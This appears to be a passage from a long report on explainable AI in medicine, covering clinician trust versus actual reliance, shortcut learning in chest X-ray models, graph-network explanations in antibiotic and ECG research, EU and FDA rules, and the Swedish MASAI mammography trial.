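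### What clinicians and patients want to know

Surveys alone would give a much more favourable picture of heatmaps. In one survey, 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM explanations of chest X-rays high marks for clarity and trust, and Ud Din and colleagues rate the study as having a low risk of bias. The JAMA experiment also used heatmaps on chest X-rays, but they did not protect clinicians from biased models. These results are compatible because the survey measured opinions, while the experiment compared diagnoses.

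Interviews are better for finding out what information people lack. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mainly wanted to know when an output was relevant to their patient and what they should do with it. The AI experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance measures. The clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, but reported little support for dealing with errors or uncertain results.

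The interviews covered eight clinicians from one country, so they cannot show how common these views are. They do suggest why even a faithful heatmap may disappoint a clinician. The heatmap shows which parts of the input the model relied on, but not whether the model works for this kind of patient or whether the result should change the treatment.

Patients and physicians may prefer different kinds of explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was more satisfied with counterfactual explanations. Satisfaction does not show that patients understood the diagnosis better or made better treatment choices.

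### Stated trust and actual reliance

Researchers often measure trust by asking questions such as "Do you trust in AI?" and "Do you trust the AI assistance?", both listed in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025). Both radiologists in the example at the start of this section could answer yes, although one accepts twice as many of the model's errors as the other. A single rating cannot show whether trust rises when the model is right and falls when it is wrong, which is what appropriate reliance requires.

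People also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. A review by Ud Din and colleagues describes a test of 27 ophthalmologists on six types of AI output, in which the doctors often overestimated their own comprehension. The review also cites an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. A doctor may therefore sincerely call an explanation useful but not examine it when the advice is unsafe.

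Trust can change while the quality of decisions stays the same, as it did when general practitioners saw the same kind of advice in different formats. To measure reliance directly, researchers can record a clinician's diagnosis before and after the advice, include cases where the model is wrong, and report how often the clinician follows correct advice and overrides incorrect advice. A mammography experiment of this kind collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists. Heatmaps, with or without numerical attributes, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their main results because people, not a model, had designed the explanations.

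### Performance on similar past cases

A doctor deciding whether to rely on a prediction may benefit more from seeing the model's past performance than from an explanation of its prediction. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 272 participants saw an AI's performance presented in one of five ways. Seeing the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but seeing its performance on earlier cases similar to the current one did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

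Suppose a model is right on 90% of all breast scans and gives a new scan a 95% probability of malignancy, but it was right on only 60 of 100 earlier scans with similarly dense tissue and small lesions. The results on similar scans give the radiologist a reason to doubt the prediction that the overall accuracy and the stated probability would not have given. A heatmap might not have given one either, since it could highlight the lesion both when the model is right and when it is wrong.

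The participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system better, so a survey of perceived understanding would have missed the benefit. The paper proposes that people learn when to rely on a system by seeing its results rather than through explanation. Its recommendations are for physicians, but the experiment does not show how physicians would use a record of those results with their own patients.

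The record is also imprecise when it is based on few cases. If a hospital has ten similar scans and the model was right on six, its true accuracy on such scans could plausibly be between about 26% and 88%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. Patients with rare conditions will have few similar cases, and they may also be the patients for whom the model is least reliable.

Someone also has to define what makes scans similar. If the software compares them using the model's internal vectors, it may match a scan that has a scanner's faint edge band mainly with others that have the same band. The model could have an excellent record on those scans because it uses the band as a shortcut, and the radiologist would get no warning when the band is misleading for a particular patient. The earlier cases also need confirmed diagnoses, which for a suspected cancer may mean waiting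 for a biopsy or years of follow-up.

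## Case studies in which an explanation was checked against outside facts

An explanation that nobody has shown to be faithful can still suggest a useful hypothesis. If a graph explainer highlights a group of atoms, a chemist can test molecules that contain it. If a heatmap highlights writing on an X-ray, a developer can move the writing and run the model again. The explanation's worth then depends on how likely the test is to reveal that the hypothesis is wrong. A laboratory experiment can easily do this, but asking an expert whether the explanation seems sensible is unlikely to.

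### Substructures that led to an antibiotic

Felix Wong and colleagues put explanations to a demanding test in their search for antibiotics, published in *Nature* in 2024. They measured how well 39,312 compounds inhibited bacteria and how toxic the compounds were to human cells. They then trained graph neural networks on the results and used the networks to predict both properties for 12,076,365 other compounds.

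The researchers then looked for a rationale in each compound with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity. A rationale is a small part of the molecule that the networks still scored as active on its own. Compounds with the same rationale formed a possible new class of antibiotics. The researchers tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, about one in 43,000 of those they had screened by computer. Compounds active against *Staphylococcus aureus* were more common in the classes based on rationales. One class worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, MRSA and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and reduced the number of MRSA bacteria in infected mice.

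The experiments tested whether molecules with a certain substructure tend to kill bacteria, but not whether the networks had relied on that substructure. A rationale is a subgraph that is enough on its own to produce the prediction. Networks can respond unpredictably to fragments unlike anything in their training data, so this may not show what they relied on in the whole molecule. A chemist looking for drugs may not care, because a substructure that works is valuable however it was found. A rationale that failed in the laboratory might still have faithfully explained a wrong prediction.

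Finding a working drug also does not by itself show that the explanation helped. *Addressing antimicrobial resistance*, a 2026 review, describes another graph network, which learned from 7,500 molecules and led researchers to abaucin, a compound active against *Acinetobacter baumannii*. That search ranked molecules by their predicted activity and found abaucin without rationales. To show that rationales help, researchers would have to compare compounds that have them with compounds that scored equally well but don't.

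*Addressing antimicrobial resistance* nevertheless presents Wong and colleagues' success as showing that such models are explainable, and leaves out the hit rates. The compounds are also still far from being approved drugs. According to Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, about 90% of drug candidates in traditional development fail before or during the first phase of human trials.

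### Shortcuts in chest X-ray models

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that this accuracy was due to the training data. The positive X-rays typically came from one source and the negative ones from another, so a network could tell them apart by recognising the source.

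They rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, many of them cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital. They trained a convolutional network on it and tested the network on X-rays from Valencia in Spain, where it lost half of its predictive performance. The Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, said in its announcement that accuracy fell by half, but in the paper the researchers measured performance by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. Simpler models showed the same drop, and it remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it.

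The drop in performance showed that something was wrong, and saliency maps then suggested a cause. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the shoulders. The style of the letters and the position of the patients differed between the two sources.

DeGrave and colleagues tested these suspicions by editing images. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative one rose about a millionfold. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive ones, multiplied the odds by about 700. These edits are better evidence than the maps because they show how the prediction changes when the suspected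 cause is changed. But they were demonstrated on individual images, so the effect sizes may not be typical.

This case also shows why external data can't replace explanations: some shortcuts work at more than one hospital. The difference in patients' positions, for example, appeared in both datasets, so a network that relied on it would keep part of its apparent accuracy in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for a minority of their models' performance, less than the external test alone would suggest.

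*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had already examined how well pneumonia models transfer between hospitals, using 158,323 X-rays from three institutions. DeGrave and colleagues cite that work as evidence that networks can use differences in the text on X-rays to detect pneumonia.

An edit to the image or a similar test is needed to confirm that a highlighted object influenced a prediction. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that maps of correct predictions highlighted the lower lungs and the margins of the heart. A finer-grained method also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations, which the paper calls possible shortcuts. The model might have used a breathing tube as a sign of severe illness, or the method might have highlighted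 the tube only because it has sharp edges. Removing the tube from the image would help decide between these possibilities.

All of these results concern convolutional networks. Researchers know less about how shortcuts work inside transformers. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), which studies bias from annotations on chest X-rays, found no earlier report that identified the internal circuit behind a shortcut in a medical vision transformer.

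### Electrocardiograms from another cohort

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity from 12 angles, called leads. In *xGNN4MI*, Maurer, Hempel and colleagues (2026) turned the leads into nodes of a graph and trained a network to distinguish normal recordings from two types of heart attack, anteroseptal (in the front of the heart) and inferior (in its lower wall). Cardiology textbooks associate anteroseptal heart attacks with leads V1 to V4 and inferior ones with leads II, III and aVF, so the researchers could compare the network's explanations with these known associations.

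The researchers ran GNNExplainer and averaged the node and edge scores for each class. They also tested the network on SHIP, a separate population study. SHIP does not identify anteroseptal heart attacks separately, so the first row of the table covers all anterior heart attacks in the SHIP results. Recall is the share of cases in each class that the network correctly identified.

| Class | Recall, original data | Recall, SHIP | Prominent leads, original data | Prominent leads, SHIP |
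|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior heart attack | 0.90 | 0.69 | V1, V2, V3 | V1, V2, V3 |
| Inferior heart attack | 0.62 | 0.94 | II, III, aVR | III, aVF, aVR |
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.32 | No clear focus | Limb leads |

The explanations for heart attacks looked much the same in both datasets and mostly matched the textbooks. Yet the network labelled 68% of the normal recordings in SHIP as heart attacks, possibly because the main spike of the heartbeat lasted longer in those recordings than in the training data.

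The explanations did not reveal this because Maurer and colleagues had calculated them only for correct predictions. That left out 148 of the 683 original test recordings and 248 of the 673 from SHIP. The excluded recordings included those of every healthy person the network mislabelled, and explanations of those errors would have been the most useful to a developer. The external cohort therefore tested the explanations only weakly, although it was a real test of the network itself.

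Lead aVR is not among the textbook leads for an inferior heart attack. Maurer and colleagues suggest that the network may have picked up a sign of cardiogenic shock, a dangerous complication. This is reasonable, but if researchers treat textbook leads as confirmation and other leads as clinical nuance, hardly any result could count against the explanation.

Another possible explanation is redundancy among the leads. Four of the 12 can be calculated from the others. By the standard definitions, aVF equals three quarters of lead III minus half of aVR, so a network that reads III and aVR already has all the information in aVF. An explainer could therefore highlight aVR even if aVR has no special role in the disease.

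A second network, which sorted recordings into five broad diagnostic groups, gives another reason for caution. For hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, the explanations highlighted leads V5 and V6, which cardiologists use in a standard index for this condition. But the network found only 25% of the hypertrophy cases, its worst result for any group, so it may have relied on the right leads but used them badly.

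Dementia researchers also use explanations of graph networks to generate hypotheses. The nodes are brain regions, and a highlighted region or connection becomes a candidate biomarker. Tewari, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, warn that labelled data are scarce and that networks trained on one cohort may be biased towards it. A highlighted region could therefore reflect how one hospital recruited or scanned its patients. Measuring the same region in new patients elsewhere would help test this.

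### Hip replacements and the clinicians' view

*Explainable temporal graph-based CNNs for predicting hip replacement risk using EHR data* (Hancox, Wong and colleagues, 2026) explains a network that predicts whether a patient will need a hip replacement within five years. Its input is the patient's primary care record, represented as a graph of diagnoses and prescriptions over time. Its training data came from 5,243 people who had the operation and 5,243 who did not.

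The researchers compared four ways of showing what influenced a prediction. Two were versions of Grad-CAM. The third, fm-act, scores each visit by how strongly the network's learned filters respond to it. The fourth, edge-act, multiplies the filters by the patient's record to score individual links between events.

Seven clinicians looked at all four displays for five patients and most often chose fm-act as the easiest to interpret, with 15 of 35 votes. They apparently saw the version of fm-act that the paper illustrates. When the researchers randomised the network's weights, that version shifted by only 0.03 on average, compared with 2.25 for another version of fm-act and 15.89 for one version of edge-act. The display that the clinicians found easiest to interpret may therefore have depended very little on what the network had learned.

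Edge-act was also most sensitive when the researchers altered the clinical codes in a record, scoring 24 to 25 against about 5 to 6 for the other methods. This comparison is less convincing because they tested edge-act by changing an existing code and measuring the effect on one link, but tested the others by adding a code and measuring the effect on a whole visit.

The clinicians agreed in 57% of their answers that the highlighted history matched what they would expect. Three thought the displays helped them understand the network moderately or greatly, three thought they helped slightly, and one was neutral. Only two considered the displays useful for clinical decisions. They found long patient histories especially hard to read.

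One clinician in the review asked what high blood pressure had to do with hip replacement. High blood pressure might stand in for age or for frequent visits to the doctor, or the display might be wrong. Hancox and colleagues also found that prescriptions strongly influenced the predictions, and they state that the patterns they extracted are not established routes to a hip replacement. The clinicians' answers cannot settle such questions, but they can help developers choose which parts of the record to alter next.

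### Leukaemia cells that experts also marked

The evidence for an explanation is weakest when agreement with experts is the only test. *Explainable AI identifies diagnostic cells of genetic AML subtypes* (Hehr, Sadafi and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known example, SCEMILA, a model trained to recognise four genetic types of acute myeloid leukaemia from blood smears. The dataset contained 81,214 images of single cells from 129 patients and 60 healthy donors. SCEMILA separated patients from donors perfectly and identified 21 of the 24 patients with acute promyelocytic leukaemia, a type that can cause fatal bleeding.

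SCEMILA, which is not a transformer, uses a convolutional network to turn each cell image into a vector, and an attention step then gives each cell a weight in the diagnosis. An expert labelled 1,983 cells from four patients without seeing these weights. For one patient with promyelocytic leukaemia, the expert judged 89% of the cells in the top quarter by attention to be relevant to the diagnosis. In the bottom quarter, the expert judged 77% to be healthy or unrelated to the disease.

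*Putting the I in AML* (De Marchi, Ciotti and colleagues, 2026), a later review of AI in acute myeloid leukaemia, lists the typical cells of three leukaemia types and reports 89% agreement between SCEMILA and experts. That figure describes a single patient, whom the researchers had chosen partly because SCEMILA's diagnosis was correct, but a reader of the review would naturally take it as an average over many patients.

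Even if the average really is 89%, it measures plausibility, because the expert judged which cells matter for diagnosing leukaemia, not which cells changed SCEMILA's output. There are also two reasons to expect the weights to agree with the expert even if they are not faithful. First, the convolutional network had previously learned from more than 300,000 cell images that experts had sorted by type, so it already distinguished cells much as an expert would. Second, in a patient whose blood is full of leukaemia cells, even a random selection would contain many relevant ones.

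SCEMILA's errors show that this agreement does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. The model missed three promyelocytic patients, assigning all of them to another type of leukaemia. Hehr and colleagues note that it still gave high attention to these patients' suspicious cells. A haematologist who checked only whether the highlighted cells looked abnormal could have accepted the wrong diagnosis.

Another of their analyses comes closer to testing faithfulness. They gave SCEMILA one cell at a time, and in all 21 correctly classified patients with promyelocytic leukaemia, it assigned the high-attention cells to that type, so these cells were sufficient for the label on their own. Running the model on the full set without them would show whether they were also necessary.

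De Marchi and colleagues propose that the real test of an explanation is whether it holds up when a haematologist examines it. In their example, a model relies on CD33, a protein on the surface of blood cells, and that reliance might reflect real biology or a staining artefact. A haematologist may well be able to tell which is more likely, but cannot tell by looking whether the model relied on CD33 in the first place.

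### Selected successes and single patients

Several of these results come from cases researchers selected because the model had succeeded. The electrocardiogram explanations covered only correct predictions, and the four leukaemia patients whose cells the expert labelled had all been diagnosed correctly by the model. *Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning for Hematologic Diagnosis from Peripheral Blood Smears* likewise shows agreement on one chosen leukaemia sample, where almost all the high-attention cells were blasts, the immature cells typical of the disease.

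Showing explanations only for correct predictions can make them seem more informative than they are. Suppose a network is right on 80 of 100 recordings, and its explanations highlight the textbook leads in 90% of both the correct cases and the errors. A paper that shows only the correct cases would report 90% agreement, and a cardiologist might take a textbook-like explanation as support for a diagnosis. But 72 correct diagnoses and 18 wrong ones would have such an explanation, so a diagnosis with one would still have an 80% chance of being right. The problem gets worse if researchers publish only the explanations that make sense.

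A hypothesis about a class of inputs can also be correct without explaining an individual result. Suppose 40% of the compounds with a certain substructure kill bacteria, compared with 5% of the others. Chemists should test that class first, since they would need an average of 2.5 tests to find each active compound instead of 20. Yet 60% of the compounds in the class would be inactive, and the network might have given any one of them a high score because of atoms outside the substructure. Chemists can accept this because they test each compound before anyone takes it.

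Averages hide the same kind of variation between patients. Even if V1 to V3 are the most important leads on average, a particular patient's diagnosis may have depended on V6. Janizek, one of the researchers behind the COVID-19 experiments, pointed out in the Allen School announcement that a model can appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many. But a shortcut that is common across thousands of X-rays may not have decided the result for a particular one. Finding out whether a side marker changed one patient's result requires replacing the marker on that patient's X-ray and running the model again.

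## Rules for high-stakes use and the evidence that could justify trust

The main EU and US provisions on explanations set no test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Most concern information about the model in general. A hospital can know a model's error rates, training data and intended patients without knowing why it labelled a particular scan "malignant", so a duty to inform users is much weaker than a duty to reveal the model's reasoning.

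### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. *Article 13* requires providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals and banks, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. They must also cover performance for particular groups "when appropriate" and the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable". The provider of a breast scan model would therefore have to tell a hospital how accurate the model is, but the article does not clearly require the provider to add an explanation function if the model lacks one.

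*Article 14*, also on the European Commission's site, requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The article mentions interpretation tools as one possible aid, and these could include heatmaps. However, the clinicians who saw heatmaps of deliberately biased models still became less accurate, so supplying a heatmap does not show that staff can interpret the output correctly.

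Under *Article 86* in the European Commission's text of the Act, patients and customers can demand a clear and meaningful explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

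This explanation concerns the deployer's decision and may include very little about the model. Suppose a hospital tells a patient that software gave her a low priority for emergency treatment, that a nurse reviewed the ranking, and that her blood pressure and oxygen level were normal. The article's wording leaves open whether the hospital would also have to find out that the software had responded mainly to her age.

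The right also covers fewer systems than its title suggests. Annex III includes emergency triage of patients and credit scoring, but its entry on credit scoring excludes software that detects financial fraud. Diagnostic products usually count as high-risk by another route, through the medical device laws listed in Annex I. The breast scan model would therefore probably fall outside Article 86, as would the network that flagged account A for fraud. (A product can belong to both annexes, and a triage tool that is also a medical device might be one.)

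AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the article to have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already contains a similar right. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR right in a case where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that describing how different data would have changed the result could be enough, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. But the GDPR right generally covers only fully automated decisions, so it would rarely apply to a diagnosis that a doctor makes with a model's help.

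Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, including medical devices.

The postponement does not cover Article 86. Under the amended schedule in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, it applies from 2 August 2026, the general starting date. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gave the same date before the change. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

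If a company first sells a scan model in July 2028 and never significantly changes its design, it can keep selling that model without meeting Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements for products covered by those laws.

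### The FDA's guidance on medical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but some software that supports clinical decisions is not legally a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains where the agency draws the line. The guidance is final, according to the FDA, but it is not binding. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets four criteria:

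1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The breast scan model fails the first criterion, so it is a device no matter how well its developers explain it. But a good explanation can help software that reads patient records avoid device regulation. The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the validation results. It also recommends showing relevant information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values.

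In one of its examples, the FDA comes close to asking for a decision-specific explanation. The example describes software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's written findings. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails the fourth criterion because doctors cannot see which information it considered, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

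The FDA treats software that fails the criterion as a device, which may need the agency's clearance or approval before sale. The recommendations mention usability testing in some cases, but no test of faithfulness. A developer could list the variables with the highest SHAP scores, even though those scores cannot in general show whether changing a variable would change the software's recommendation.

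Urgency also matters, because the FDA considers a professional unlikely to have time to review the basis for a time-critical recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, provided the tool meets the other criteria. But if the same tool predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains a device that the FDA intends to oversee, as does a sepsis alarm.

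For machine-learning products that are devices, the FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* sets out principles that the agency developed with its Canadian and British counterparts. They include a model's "logic", meaning how it reached an output, among many kinds of useful information, to be given when it is available and easy to understand. They also cover confidence intervals, known failure modes, patients who are poorly represented in the data, and instructions for testing the device at a new site. The principles describe good practice and are not legally binding.

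### Whether trust requires an explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for using models that people can follow directly, such as short lists of rules, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. One of her premises is that a separate explanation cannot match a complex model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and users may not know which cases those are.

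Rudin's other main premise is that interpretable models are often just as accurate. For predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences did about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use. She concluded that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. She also made a milder proposal, which would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are.

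The first premise applies to explanations meant to approximate a whole model, so an explanation can still correctly answer a narrow question, such as whether a prediction changes when a developer covers the side marker on an X-ray. The second premise has to be tested for each task and is most plausible for tables of meaningful variables. In Uddin's comparison of card fraud models, boosted decision trees beat both the transformer and the graph neural network, although a large collection of trees is also hard to follow.

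Interpretable models are harder to build for images. Rudin and colleagues have built networks that compare parts of an image with learned examples, but users can see only which example the network matched, not why it matched. Building the explanation into a network also doesn't guarantee that the explanation is sound, since some self-explaining graph networks select irrelevant nodes. Still, Rudin's milder proposal would take little effort and would show hospitals how much accuracy they gain by accepting an opaque model.

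*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, advises against requiring explanations of single predictions and recommends thorough validation, including on data from other hospitals. The paper argues that a heatmap shows which part of an image a model used, but not which feature it used there. A bright area on the heatmap of a chest X-ray might reflect a sign of pneumonia, the border of the heart or a texture that no radiologist would notice. Clinicians tend to assume that the model used the same feature they would have used. The paper argues that explanations can still help developers find faults.

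Validation also has gaps. The COVID-19 models that DeGrave and colleagues tested could keep part of their apparent accuracy at a second hospital because a shortcut worked there too. Good average accuracy is little help to a doctor whose patient is unlike those in the test data. But these gaps justify showing an explanation only if it helps the doctor notice that the model is wrong, and the evidence that current heatmaps do this is weak.

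The philosopher Alex John London goes further in defending opaque models. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that the mechanism of lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, is still uncertain. Doctors use such drugs because of evidence that they help. London argues that if medicine accepts this for drugs, it should not give up diagnostic accuracy just to get a model that people can explain.

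A convincing explanation of why a treatment should work can be wrong. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these heartbeats were associated with sudden death. Doctors learned of the harm only through a randomised trial, in which patients who took either of two such drugs died more than twice as often as those who took a placebo.

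The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a model's behaviour can change when a hospital buys a new scanner, whereas a tablet contains the same substance in every hospital. Doctors can also measure lithium in a patient's blood and watch the response, but if a model wrongly labels a scan "benign", they may not discover the error for months. London's argument is strongest for the few models that have been through trials of similar quality to those for drugs.

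Others hold that good results are not enough because people are owed reasons. One argument for this is that patients cannot consent to something they do not understand. A woman deciding about a biopsy needs to know how likely cancer is, what the biopsy involves and perhaps that software influenced the advice. She can decide without knowing which patches of the scan raised the software's score, so consent alone does not require an explanation of each score.

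The need to contest decisions is a stronger reason to require explanations. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), from the Austrian Sozialministerium, the ministry responsible for consumer protection, states that an explanation is often necessary for claiming compensation or taking legal action. Suppose a bank freezes account A because C's payment completed a circle of transfers. If the bank tells A's owner this, she can show that C was repaying a loan, but she has nothing to dispute if she learns only that the system is right 95% of the time. An unfaithful explanation could be even worse, because she might spend weeks defending a payment that had no effect on the decision.

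Patients can challenge an AI diagnosis on grounds other than the model's reasoning. In *The Four Dimensions of Contestable AI Diagnostics* (2020), the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued that patients need information about the data a system uses, its possible biases, its performance, and how work is divided between the system and the health professionals. A hospital can supply most of this without explaining how the system computed any single output.

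The argument from responsibility is that a doctor who cannot give reasons for a decision cannot properly answer for it. A doctor can reply that the model has a good record on similar patients, which is a legitimate reason to rely on it. But this reply fails if there were signs that the patient was unusual, or if the hospital never checked the record.

These positions partly address different questions. Validation can show whether a hospital should adopt a model, while contestability concerns whether one person was treated correctly. Reasons matter most when a decision denies someone something and no later test will reveal a mistake, as with a refused loan, and less when a biopsy will soon show whether the model was right.

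### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden shows how much a hospital can learn without explanations of individual decisions. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main results in The Lancet in January. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. They excluded 19 women from the analysis (HealthDay, *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*, 2026).

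The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* reports that each score covers roughly 10% of examinations. The average would then be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a similar reduction in workload, 44%, and also gives the detection rates below.

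| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, so they include cancers that the first screening missed. Sensitivity is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5% for the AI group. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI-supported reading did not lead to meaningfully more interval cancers. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the 12% reduction in interval cancers was not. The abstract on cancer.fr (2026) gives the same confidence interval for specificity in both groups, 98.4% to 98.6%.

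The researchers had checked safety before the trial finished. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. The detection rates were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. At that stage, the researchers reported only that detection had not declined.

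It is less clear how much the extra detection benefited patients. Radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers might have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The position paper takes a more favourable view because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The results do not include deaths from breast cancer, which take many years to measure.

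The software, Transpara, uses convolutional networks, so the trial is not direct evidence about transformers or graph neural networks. It marked suspicious regions for radiologists to inspect but did not explain why it marked them. The trial compared the whole procedure with standard reading, so it cannot show whether the marks helped.

A trial of this kind measures the effects of some unknown faults. If the software relied on a shortcut that harmed these women, the results would include that harm. But a shortcut that worked well in Sweden would remain hidden and could fail on another country's equipment. A version with a new algorithm would also need new evidence. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study, used version 1.7.3 of Transpara, which the manufacturer says has the same algorithm as the trial's version 1.7.0.

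Even a trial this large provides little information about small groups. The two arms had roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers. A group that made up 5% of the participants would have had about four or five in each arm, far too few to show whether AI-supported reading was safe for that group.

The trial is good evidence that a similar Swedish programme could adopt this software without explaining each score. It does not explain why a particular woman's mammogram received a 10, but further imaging or a biopsy can show whether she has cancer, which is probably what she most wants to know.

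### When an explanation helps with alarms

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients, of whom 5%, or 50, are ill. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it raises an alarm for 40 of them and misses 10. Its specificity is 90%, so it also raises an alarm for 95 of the 950 healthy patients. Staff receive 135 alarms, of which only about 30% are for patients who are ill.

Explanations of these alarms are useful only if they help staff tell the 40 true ones from the 95 false ones. The table compares following up every alarm with two possible results of dismissing those whose heatmaps look unconvincing to staff.

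| Unconvincing heatmaps | Ill patients followed up | Healthy patients followed up | Share ill | Ill patients dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff ignore the heatmaps | 40 | 95 | 30% | 0 |
| 20% of true and 20% of false alarms | 32 | 76 | 30% | 8 |
| 5% of true and 60% of false alarms | 38 | 38 | 50% | 2 |

In the second row, staff would do just as well by dismissing every fifth alarm at random. The workload falls, but eight ill patients go without follow-up. In the third row, the heatmaps contain useful information. The effect depends on how often a heatmap looks convincing in each group:

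$$\frac{\text{ill}}{\text{healthy}}\text{ after}=\frac{40}{95}\times\frac{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{ill})}{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{healthy})}=\frac{40}{95}\times\frac{0.95}{0.40}=1$$

If the two probabilities are equal, the fraction on the right is 1 and the heatmap adds nothing, however clear or reassuring it looks.

Faithfulness does not guarantee that the probabilities differ. If most false alarms come from benign lesions that resemble cancer, a faithful heatmap will highlight a lesion in both true and false alarms. The heatmaps would be more useful if 57 of the 95 false alarms came from the scanner's faint edge band and the highlighting showed this. Staff could then dismiss those alarms, though it would be better for the developer to fix the model.

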